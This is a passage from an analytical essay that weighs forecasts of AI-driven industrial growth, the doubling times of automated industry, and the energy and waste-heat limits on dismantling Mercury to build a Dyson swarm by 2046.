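Governments could also slow progress. In Habryka's dialogue, Kokotajlo admitted to assuming that governments and companies wouldn't delay AI by more than a year, although he hoped for a delay of several years. Erdil thought there was a real chance, though well below 50%, that regulation, poor coordination and similar obstacles would keep economic growth from speeding up even tenfold. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so a tenfold speedup would mean 30%, the rate Epoch AI gives when describing the usual arguments for explosive growth. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would take about 99 years to reach 1% of the Sun's output. Someone could therefore expect growth that economists regard as astonishing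 and still not expect a swarm until the 2120s.

### Nobody has worked out how hard it is

Denain and Ho of Epoch AI take the agnostic view in their July 2026 essay. They question the assumption that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main limit on technology. They argue that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, and that unless AI can do more or less anything, when a technology arrives depends a lot on how hard it is to develop.

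Denain and Ho don't think GDP forecasts or comparisons with biology can replace forecasts of specific technologies. A GDP forecast is little help in judging whether a particular machine will exist, and an economy a hundred times larger might or might not have spread to the stars. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about factories. Denain and Ho could think of only one public study that projects a technology's growth using assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's on solar power, and they want similar studies of other technologies.

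Denain and Ho respond to the obvious objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by arguing that nobody needs to. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build a technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, people would at least know which further abilities to argue about. Denain and Ho cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as evidence that analysis can precede engineering. He worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. They admit that they chose favourable examples. Tsiolkovsky's equation also didn't show when a rocket would reach space, so the example is little help in judging whether something could be built within twenty years.

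This agnosticism counts against confident slow forecasts as much as fast ones. For example, after Jordan Stone stated that building a Dyson swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, Kokotajlo, commenting as kokotajlod, asked why Stone was confident that it would take more than 20.

Stone conceded that the range seemed arbitrary. He had started from Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 plan for dismantling Mercury, which he remembered as taking about 36 years. He thought its five-year construction time for each solar collector was too long for a world with AGI, but the plan also did not account for refining materials and building infrastructure. So he had rebuilt the model and tried other assumptions, such as mining asteroids instead of Mercury.

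Kokotajlo replied that a starting colony of 10⁹ kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to reach Mercury's mass of roughly 10²³ kilograms. That is about 47 doublings, which would take about four years at one doubling a month. He noted that his estimate ignored limits such as getting rid of heat. Stone then said that turning asteroid material into a collector might take only days or weeks, and that the real limit might be a rare material for onboard computers, or argon for the engines.

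If collectors took days or weeks to make, little of the twenty-year minimum would remain. But Kokotajlo's monthly doubling was also an assumption, and nobody in the exchange offered a measured doubling time. His starting colony also weighs a million tonnes, over 2,000 times as much as the International Space Station. Another commenter, David T, objected that most of the technology doesn't exist yet. He compared today's small, underfunded space-manufacturing projects to a medieval blacksmith, and the self-copying factory in deep space to a modern gigafactory. He conceded that a research effort larger than the Apollo programme could close the gap faster.

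### Where the sides really part

Both sides accept that energy use could eventually grow far faster than it does now. They part on these points:

- Will AI learn unfamiliar work well enough to replace people across the economy by the mid-2030s, or does that take until the 2050s or later?
- Once AI can do the thinking, do robots take over the mines and factories within about four years, or do adoption, permits and tacit knowledge stretch this to decades?
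- Does automated industry double every few months, or every year or two?
- How many rounds of experiments and first-of-a-kind plants does the technology need, and how far can more intelligence reduce them?
- Would governments, or whoever controls the AI, let industry grow that fast?
- How much should anyone trust a chain of plausible steps that ends somewhere this strange? Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about this before they had discussed any of the evidence.

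## How fast an automated industry could double

To grow from today's energy supply to 1% of the Sun's output by the end of 2046, an industry would have to double every 4.5 months if it started at the end of 2032, or every 2.6 months if it started at the end of 2038. No fully automated industry exists, so people have estimated how fast one could double from the accounts of today's factories, the physics of energy, the price of robots and the breeding of animals. Their estimates range from about two years down to a few days.

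### What industry buys from itself

The most thorough estimate comes from Damon Binder, a physicist by training at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he asks how fast the American economy could copy itself if robots and AI did all the work and no other technology changed.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder starts from input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from the others, such as the dollars of steel that go into a dollar's worth of cars. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950. By Binder's account, the projection came within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the 2017 US tables, which cover about 400 industries, with figures for the buildings and machines each industry owns and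 how fast they wear out.

A made-up economy with only two industries, steelworks and machine shops, shows how the calculation works. Building a machine takes 10 tonnes of steel. Each machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year. With 150 machines, the best split is 50 in steelworks and 100 in machine shops, because the steelworks then make 1,000 tonnes a year, exactly what the shops need to build 100 new machines. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the number of machines doubles in about twelve and a half months, or just under fifteen if a tenth of them wear out every year.

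At present this economy would stop growing once it ran out of people to operate the machines. If one robot operated each machine instead, and a robot took a tenth as much steel and shop time to build as a machine, the doubling time without wear would rise only from 12.5 to 13.7 months.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries at once. The result is the fastest growth possible when the economy has the ideal mix of industries and reinvests all its output. He then adds the complications one at a time. Each row below includes the adjustments from the rows above it, and the times are in months.

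| Adjustment | Plants staffed around the clock, with realistic downtime | Plants running every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Industry pays for robots and computers | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 12 | 7 |
| New plant takes time to build | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 26 | 15 |

He thinks a robot economy would fall somewhere between the two columns. Robots add little to the total because a $30,000 robot working almost non-stop would do human labour worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. In his later essay, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly. But in his own series, tenfold costs lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

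Assuming fossil fuels also makes the estimated doubling times shorter, but a Dyson swarm's industry can't run on oil. When Binder replaces fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time is about a year and a half before he allows for construction or consumption. In replies to readers of the series, he agreed that four hours of storage isn't enough.

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for the fastest growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output and would need to make up 17%. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

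### Faster methods without new inventions

Factories designed for people are a poor fit for robots. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines industry without the offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems that exist only because people work there. He also assumes that AI runs the average plant more like the best ones, and that durable machines are replaced with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in thirty years, so building a machine to last that long would be mostly wasted effort.

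He also lets the economy go back to older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers but used less machinery per tonne, which is a good trade-off when robots supply the labour. For 97 goods he can compare across the decades, his model picks the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017.

His central estimate is that the industry could double in four to eight months if people consume nothing. The changes he trusts most support the slower end of that range. Removing everything that exists for human workers gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months, and also using old methods for goods measured in physical units cuts it to about seven and a half. A doubling time below five months requires nearly all the changes at once, including some he calls uncertain.

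Construction time becomes a bigger problem as growth speeds up. In Binder's simplest model, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL),

where a is the new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year and L is the wait, in years, before new capital starts work. With a = 2 and no wait, capital doubles every 4.2 months. A six-month wait lengthens that to 7.3 months. If engineers then make the machines twice as productive, the doubling time falls to 4.9 months, compared with 2.1 if there were no wait. To keep the waits short, Binder assumes that robot crews match the fastest construction on record and that permits take no time at all.

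### How fast energy supply could copy itself

A power system can't double faster than it generates the energy needed to build another one. Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate that much energy. For the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designed a system that would take about ten days, counting its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

The panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. Everything lasts one year instead of the usual twenty-five, because in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough for its output to pay for its replacements.

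Chemistry limits how far the energy payback time can fall. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Gibbs free energy, whatever the process. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. If every material in Binder's system were made with the minimum energy, the payback time would fall from ten days to about three.

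Factories also take energy to build, and materials take time to move. When Binder accounts for both, the shortest doubling time for energy supply is about ten days to a month.

This limit applies only to energy. In Binder's model of an economy using current technology, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools then hold growth back. He thinks mining and smelting could keep up with faster energy growth, but robots, vehicles and chips might not. The design is also untested. Nobody makes its solar cells at scale, and its battery catalyst, which has to last a year, has lasted only hundreds of hours in trials. Binder had Anthropic's AI model Claude estimate the size of the factories. His result is good evidence that energy doesn't rule out a four-month doubling time, but it doesn't show that the rest of industry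 could double that fast.

### Robots that get cheaper as they multiply

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought is much rougher, but it includes the tendency of products to get cheaper as people make more of them, which Binder leaves out.

Their one-off tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour amounts to only 3.3 doublings, and the threefold gain it includes from better-run firms looks too high. Binder reports that a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and that about a third of the productivity spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management.

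Davidson and Hadshar use figures for American manufacturing to estimate how long the first doubling of robots and factories would take. In 2022 the sector added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note has "billion", evidently a typo). At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

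They also estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot working day and night at a good worker's pace might do six times as much work. At $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of existing factories, and a fast-growing industry has to build new ones. Including the cost of new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one. In the same appendix, they nevertheless estimate that the first doubling would take "on the order of a few years".

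After that they apply Wright's law, also called the experience curve. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of making one falls by a fixed percentage. If k is the number of doublings it takes to halve the cost, then

cost = starting cost × (total made / total made at the start)^(−1/k).

When robots cost half as much to build, the same factories can build twice as many, so the doubling time also halves. If the cost halves every k doublings, the doubling time after n doublings is the original doubling time multiplied by 2^(−n/k).

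Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable figures for robots, so they estimate k from other industries. It ranges from 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy, and is about 3 for the economy as a whole. They settle on a range of 1 to 5 for robots. With k = 3 and a first doubling of one year, the first four doublings take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. If doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, any number of doublings would fit into less than five years.

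The doubling time cannot keep falling forever. At a constant one year each, the 37.5 doublings needed would take 37.5 years. If the doubling time fell to six weeks and no further, which is how fast rats multiply in good conditions, they would take seven and a half years, a larger saving than from any other step in the argument.

Binder calculated how fast the US economy could have copied itself, with free labour, in various years since 1947, and found that the rate has more than halved. This counts against the idea that industry copies itself faster as it gains experience, because American industry gained a great deal of experience in those decades. The rate fell because firms saved labour by buying more machinery. Experience curves measure cost in money, and some of the savings come from using less labour, which an automated industry would get almost free anyway. Davidson and Hadshar could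 reply that automated firms would try to save machinery instead. That is plausible, but past experience curves don't measure how quickly they would succeed.

Their estimate of how fast robots could eventually double also depends on the number of robots they start from. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been made, and the Earth could power 100 trillion, so production would grow a billionfold. With k = 5 the doubling time would fall to a few days, and with k = 1 to less than a second, so the curve clearly can't hold over the whole range.

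They admit that factories and machine tools may improve more slowly than robots, because the world has already built so many that fewer doublings remain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that energy capture on Earth could grow about 3,000-fold, or 11.6 doublings. Over that range, k = 3 would cut a one-year doubling time to 25 days, and k = 5 would cut it to about two and a half months.

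### Flies, rats and bacteria

Davidson and Hadshar use living organisms to estimate how fast robots could ever double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build complicated machines. A fruit fly, which has a brain, matures in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours.

The two Forethought writers call the rapid multiplication of flies a proof of concept, but they acknowledge that nobody can program a fly and that flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. Flies that multiply this fast also live on food that something else has made, while an automated industry has to start from rock. Binder makes a similar point about algae, which can double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

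Larger replicators should also take longer to copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on machines that copy themselves, estimates that for replicators of the same design, copying time grows in proportion to length, and so with the cube root of mass, because parts move at the same speed but have further to go. If a fruit fly weighing about a milligram were scaled up to a 100-kilogram robot, its doubling time would rise from 29 hours to about 18 months. Robots and flies are built differently, so this is only a rough check, but it removes most of the apparent conflict between insects that double in a day and factories that double in a year.

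The same rule suggests starting with small machines. A reader of Binder's series estimated that a machine shop a fifth of normal size would double in about five weeks, since most processes would run five times faster. Such a shop makes tiny products, so the reader planned to multiply the small machines first and use them to build full-sized ones later. He admitted that his analysis was much cruder than Binder's and that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way.

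*What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) derives a minimum doubling time for chemical self-replicators from those constants. This limit doesn't show how long it would take to invent a programmable industry that copies itself as fast as living things do.

### How fast robot production grows now

Present production grows much more slowly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that robot output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type. Makers built about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and that output doubles every eight years. They also built 81,000 four-legged robots, whose output doubles every ten months. Humanoid output doubles every six months, but from a base of only 16,000, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

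Reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are a possible bottleneck. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, including six of a type of which the world makes about three million a year. Current production of that type could therefore supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is still 30 times 2025 output. Denain and Rivière think urgent demand could raise reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. If that demand arrived at the end of 2027, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030.

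They also looked at how quickly output of other goods grew when demand jumped. The last column below converts their growth figures into doubling times.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
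| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

The fastest cases come close to the 4.5-month doubling time needed from 2032, but governments increased tank and plane production that quickly by taking workers, steel and car factories away from other uses. That works only while the new industry is a small part of the economy. An industry that has to double 37 times soon outgrows the sectors it could take resources from and has to build everything itself.

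Denain and Rivière acknowledge that they leave out robots building robots and superhuman AI running the factories. They expect robots to speed up production after the first few waves. Their figures describe the years before an industrial explosion and are weak evidence about its later speed.

### What the estimates leave out, and the replies

Land doesn't appear in input-output tables because no industry produces it. By Binder's figures, covering all the land on Earth with his solar film would supply about 300 times the world's present energy use. That is enough for only about eight of the 37.5 doublings, fewer than Forethought's 11.6.

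Ores get poorer as mining expands. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would be mining ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it rises at least a hundredfold. He argues that aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and that mining is too small a part of the economy to slow growth much. That argument holds for the first few doublings. But he later claims that copper would run short only after solar film covers most of the land. This looks optimistic, because by his own figures the system would use up known copper resources with less than a third of the land covered.

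Davidson and Hadshar barely model resource limits. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or mined more efficiently.

On regulation, Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so any country that refused to build one would fall behind a country that did. He also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI arrives. That may be fair if the question is whether explosive growth ever happens, but with a deadline in 2046, five years of slow adoption would use up more than a third of the time left after 2032.

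Some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before industry needed more workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. Growth to planetary scale would depend on this, because twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings.

In the comments on Binder's series, one reader thought advanced chips might be the tightest bottleneck, perhaps after a few doublings. Binder was sceptical, because chips make up a small share of the capital that the economy he describes needs, but he said he hadn't investigated in detail. Another reader asked who would buy all this output if people stayed in control, and whether anyone would simply start building Dyson spheres. The best answer he got was that arms races and attempts to remake the world have no natural limit. He found those scenarios too specific to be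 the normal future of economic growth. He has a point, because the ability to double an economy every year doesn't give anyone a reason to do it 37 times.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to Davidson and Hadshar's robot doubling times, because both estimates assume that AI and robots can already do all the work.

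### What each doubling time means for 2046

The table starts from today's energy supply of 20 terawatts and assumes growth begins at the end of the year shown. "Reached" means industry captures 1% of the Sun's output before the end of 2046.

| Doubling time | Basis | Energy use in 2046, start 2032 | Date of 1%, start 2032 | Energy use in 2046, start 2038 | Date of 1%, start 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
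| 3 years | Robot output now | 25 times today's | 2145 | 6 times today's | 2151 |
| 2 years | US methods, people consume part of output | 130 times | End of 2107 | 16 times | End of 2113 |
| 1 year | US methods, nearly everything reinvested | 16,000 times | Mid-2070 | 260 times | Mid-2076 |
| 8 months | Better methods, slow end | 2 million times | End of 2057 | 4,100 times | End of 2063 |
| 4 months | Better methods, fast end | Reached | Mid-2045 | 17 million times | Mid-2051 |
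| 1 year, falling to 6 weeks | Experience curve, k = 3 | Reached | Mid-2040 | Reached | Mid-2046 |
| 1 month | Slow end of the energy limit | Reached | Early 2036 | Reached | Early 2042 |

If the industry doubled at a constant rate, only the fast end of Binder's estimate for existing methods would meet the 2046 deadline, and only with the earlier start. Even that case would miss it if the first two doublings took six years, as in his model of today's economy, because the date would move from mid-2045 to late 2050. Faster methods would presumably shorten that delay, and a small group of factories set up only to copy itself might avoid most of it.

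If technology keeps improving as industry grows, industry could meet the deadline from either starting date, though starting in 2038 would leave only about six months to spare. All the dates also assume that industry keeps its pace after it runs out of room on Earth. At least 25 of the 37.5 doublings would have to happen in space, and there is no input-output table for mining on Mercury that could be used to estimate how fast industry would double there.

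## Material, energy and waste heat in building a Dyson swarm

Industry in space needs rock, power and a way to get rid of heat. The best-known calculation of how it could grow into a Dyson swarm starts with robots taking Mercury apart.

### Mercury in 31 years

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked why we see no sign of aliens. They argued that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could send probes to every reachable galaxy using the energy its star emits in about six hours. To show that a civilisation could realistically collect that much energy, they had to show that a swarm was fairly easy to build.

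Mercury has been proposed as a source of material for a Dyson swarm because it is close to the Sun, rich in iron and small. Lifting a kilogram out of Mercury's gravity takes about nine megajoules. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) gives 63 megajoules for the Earth and nearly zero for the asteroids.

Their plan is a loop. Robots mine Mercury and launch the material, factories in orbit turn it into solar collectors, and the collectors beam power back so that the robots can mine faster. They made five assumptions:

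- A third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the power lifts material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds, processing material and losses.
- It takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors in the right orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is good enough for collectors.

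"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates the collectors' mass per square metre by dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. The result is 3.92 kilograms, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

The first square kilometre of panels catches about nine gigawatts of sunlight and delivers three, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting material off Mercury. This lifts 33 kilograms a second, enough for about 130 square kilometres of collectors a year. New collectors supply no power for five years, but when they start work, there are hundreds of times as many as before. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

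The five years is the delay between mining and a working collector, though people often remember it as a doubling time, as Kokotajlo did. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the plan's collectors double every seven or eight months on average. The last material to leave Mercury needs another five years of processing, so the swarm is finished after about 36 years. That may be where Jordan Stone's figure of 36 came from.

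A shorter delay speeds the project up a lot, though not quite in proportion. In a simplified version of the model, where lifting each kilogram takes the planet's average of 5.5 megajoules, dismantling Mercury takes about 33 years. With a six-month delay it takes about five years, compared with Kokotajlo's three, and with a one-month delay it takes about a year and a half, compared with his six months.

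The model is this fast partly because it leaves out the work of building mines, refineries, launchers and orbital factories. It assumes their capacity keeps up with the power supply, however fast that grows. In the model, each collector generates the energy used to make and launch it in under three days. In a later online discussion, Sandberg said that his "main headache" was working out how many of each machine to build at each point. Binder's work on factories suggests that this choice has a large effect on the doubling time.

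The 31-year schedule also has no start date. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that self-copying machines and AI will plausibly be available "over the next few millennia". They see no fundamental technological barrier to a major government setting up a small mining operation on Mercury, but their schedule depends on a fully automated version. The paper is therefore decent evidence that a swarm could be built within decades of that technology arriving, but it provides no evidence about when the technology will arrive.

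### The second-law dispute

A commenter on LessWrong claimed that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. His argument starts from the fact that mirrors and lenses, however good, can't make sunlight more intense at the target than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, the target would get hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy forever.

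He calculated the most sunlight that mirrors could direct onto Mercury by multiplying the Sun's output by the square of the ratio of Mercury's radius to the Sun's. The method is right, but he took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's and got about 10¹⁵ watts. He read one of the paper's graphs as showing 10²⁴ watts reaching the planet, a billion times more.

The ratio is nowhere near half a million. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026), a design study for a sunshade in space, uses 696,300 kilometres for the Sun's radius. Smith gives 2,440 for Mercury's, so the Sun's radius is about 285 times as large. The optical limit is therefore

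3.8 × 10²⁶ / 285² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ watts.

His figure was too low by a factor of about three million. Still, 10²⁴ watts is about 200 times the corrected limit, so if the plan relied on mirrors to focus sunlight onto Mercury, he would have been right that it couldn't work.

Sandberg replied, "We do not assume mirrors." As he remembered it, the collectors turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves, and receivers on Mercury pick up the beams. These conversions waste some energy, but far too little to change the conclusion.

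That isn't quite what he and Armstrong wrote. The critic had quoted the part about mirrors but left out the part about converting the light into useful work. The preprint says the lightest design would use very large mirrors, and Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk about the same work, calls most of the swarm "huge mirrors". The mirrors focus light onto heat engines or solar cells in the swarm, which convert it before anything goes to Mercury. Another participant pointed out that the published article cuts the whole launch section to one paragraph, so people were also arguing about different texts.

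Converting sunlight to electricity overcomes the objection because the optical limit applies to heat and light from a hot body, but not to work. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* explains that extracting work removes energy from a system but no entropy. The entropy has to leave with the waste heat, and each joule of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. A collector can therefore radiate a modest amount of low-temperature heat into space and send on the rest of the energy as electricity. An ideal collector at 400 kelvin could convert about 93% of the sunlight it absorbs, though Armstrong and Sandberg assume only a third. Wright calculates that an enormous, very cold Dyson sphere could in principle reach 99.9%.

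Once the energy has been converted to electricity, you can concentrate any amount of it in a small space. Kokotajlo pointed out that laboratories already make things hotter than the surface of the Sun, and could do so using solar power. This creates no free energy, because an engine running between the hot object and the Sun would at best return the work used to heat the object.

The critic stuck to his argument, but the discussion moved on to a better one, that even if the power could reach Mercury, most of it would end up as heat there. Kokotajlo accepted that melting the equipment was a problem and that the paper should have dealt with it.

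### How fast Mercury can cool

In space, the only practical way to lose large amounts of heat is to radiate it. A black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 1,000 kelvin, that is about 57 kilowatts per square metre. Mercury's surface area is 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, so the whole planet at 1,000 kelvin would radiate 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. About 4% of that capacity would go to shedding heat absorbed from sunlight.

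thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, works out what this does to the 31-year plan. If all of the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. At 10²⁴ watts it would still be about 22,000 kelvin. The best heat-resistant material the post mentions, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000, while Mercury's own rock and iron melt at around 2,000. The post concludes that the job would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

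How much longer depends on three things: how much material you process on the planet, how much heat each kilogram leaves there, and how hot you let the surface get. The time is

t = m × q / (A × σ × T⁴),

where m is the mass, q the heat per kilogram and A the surface area.

Launching can produce fairly little waste heat. If a tenth of the launchers' power turns into heat, lifting a kilogram off Mercury initially leaves about one megajoule of heat behind. The average for the whole planet is only 0.6 megajoules per kilogram, because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. If Mercury radiates this heat at 1,000 kelvin, removing the whole planet would take about 1,500 years. With launchers that waste half of their power, as the blog post assumes, it would take about 13,500 years.

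Refining takes much more energy than lifting. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, puts simple aluminium production at 80 megajoules of electricity per kilogram. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply a similar figure, since lifting takes nine megajoules per kilogram, a tenth of the total, which leaves 81 for everything else. The table uses 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram. That is probably high for plain metal, because some of the energy stays in the metal as chemical energy, but solar cells and electronics need more processing.

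The "10-gram swarm" in the table weighs 10 grams per square metre and orbits at 0.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A complete swarm would weigh 4.5 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or 0.14% of Mercury's mass.

| Work done on Mercury | Mass (kg) | Heat per kg | Time at 700 K | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 1,500 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the whole planet | 3.3 × 10²³ | 0.6 MJ | 6,200 years | 1,500 years | 300 years |
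| Refine Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors | 1.65 × 10²³ | 100 MJ | 510,000 years | 120,000 years | 24,000 years |
| Launch a full 10-gram swarm | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 1 MJ | 14 years | 3.4 years | 8 months |
| Refine a full 10-gram swarm | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 100 MJ | 1,400 years | 340 years | 66 years |
| Refine a 1% 10-gram swarm | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 100 MJ | 14 years | 3.4 years | 8 months |
| Refine a 1% swarm at 0.8 grams | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 100 MJ | 13 months | 3 months | 19 days |

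These are the shortest times that cooling allows, assuming the whole surface is at the same temperature and works at full capacity from the first day. Heat therefore rules out the plan as Armstrong and Sandberg wrote it, by a very wide margin if the refineries are on the planet. Heat doesn't rule out a thin swarm that captures 1% of the Sun's output.

Temperature matters most because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Smith gives 722 kelvin as the highest temperature on Mercury's surface today, so the 700-kelvin column assumes the whole planet is about as hot as its hottest point is now. Furnaces can run at 1,000 kelvin, but ordinary computer chips and motors can't, and their coolers would have to release heat into surroundings hot enough to glow red. A plan that needs 1,500 kelvin would require machines to work on ground close to melting.

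Heat also limits the rate of production. Doubling the number of factories doubles the output of collectors until the planet is as hot as the machines can stand. After that, extra factories on the surface don't increase output. At 1,000 kelvin and 100 megajoules per kilogram, Mercury could produce 1.3 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of collectors a year, which is 0.3% of a full 10-gram swarm.

Without a heat limit, the industry that doubles every four months from the end of 2032 would capture 1% of the Sun's output in mid-2045. If it did all its refining on Mercury at 1,000 kelvin, it would reach the heat limit when the swarm captured about 0.14% of sunlight, and the rest would take nearly three years instead of eleven months. That would delay completion to mid-2047, just past the deadline. At 1,500 kelvin, the delay would be about ten days. Heat is therefore a serious design problem for a 1% swarm, but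 it would delay the work by years rather than centuries, and the builders have several ways to avoid it.

### Making the collectors lighter

Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are so heavy because the calculation spreads half of Mercury's mass over the swarm's area. The resulting 3.92 kilograms per square metre is how much material Mercury can supply, rather than how much a collector needs. In the same passage, they say the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. An iron film that thin weighs about eight grams per square metre. The 10-gram swarm is therefore close to what they had in mind, but it leaves only about two grams per square metre for the struts, steering, power conversion and transmitter. That isn't much, although a few heavy power stations could each serve a large area of mirror.

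Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, which sets a minimum mass per square metre for the swarm's collectors. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts this limit at about 0.8 grams per square metre. If a collector is lighter than that, the push from sunlight exceeds the pull of the Sun's gravity and it flies away. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so the limit is the same in every orbit. A full swarm at this limit would need 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms of material at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and about a sixth as much at 0.4 times that distance.

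Sandberg now prefers this kind of design, with statite-style foil collectors that use the pressure of sunlight to stay in place instead of orbiting. He says they would need so little material that the biggest asteroids could supply it, leaving Mercury intact.

Moving the swarm inwards also saves material, since halving its distance from the Sun cuts the area it needs to a quarter. Harry puts his swarm at ten solar radii, where a full sphere has about 74 times less area than at 0.4 times the Earth's distance. He says capturing 1% of the Sun's output there would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass, made into half-millimetre foil. This looks like a mistake, because that much foil would cover the whole sphere, and a 1% swarm would need only a hundredth of it.

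Placing collectors closer to the Sun saves material but makes them hotter. At ten solar radii, a dark sheet that radiates from both sides would be at about 1,500 kelvin. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) calculates that a complete shell one millimetre thick, made from all of the asteroid belt's material, would have to lie within 0.09 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where its temperature would be about 1,000 kelvin. A close orbit might still be worthwhile for computing. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) reports an argument that hot, compact swarms do more computing per kilogram, as long as their parts don't melt.

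Thin swarms are also harder to maintain. *Dust to Dust* (2026) finds that a full Dyson swarm on random, unsteered orbits would destroy itself immediately. Robots could tend the collectors and recycle the wreckage, as *Ground to Dust* (2025) suggests, but sunlight would blow the finest debris away, so the swarm would keep needing new material. Armstrong and Sandberg don't count collisions among the major difficulties, because workable sets of orbits exist and the collectors have plenty of energy for small corrections. They may be right about a 1% swarm, which leaves nearly all of the sky empty, but putting engines and fuel on every sheet of foil will make it hard to stay under ten grams.

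### Moving the work off the planet

The table shows that refining produces about a hundred times as much waste heat as launching. The obvious solution is to launch unrefined rock and refine it in orbit, where a factory's radiators can be as large as needed.

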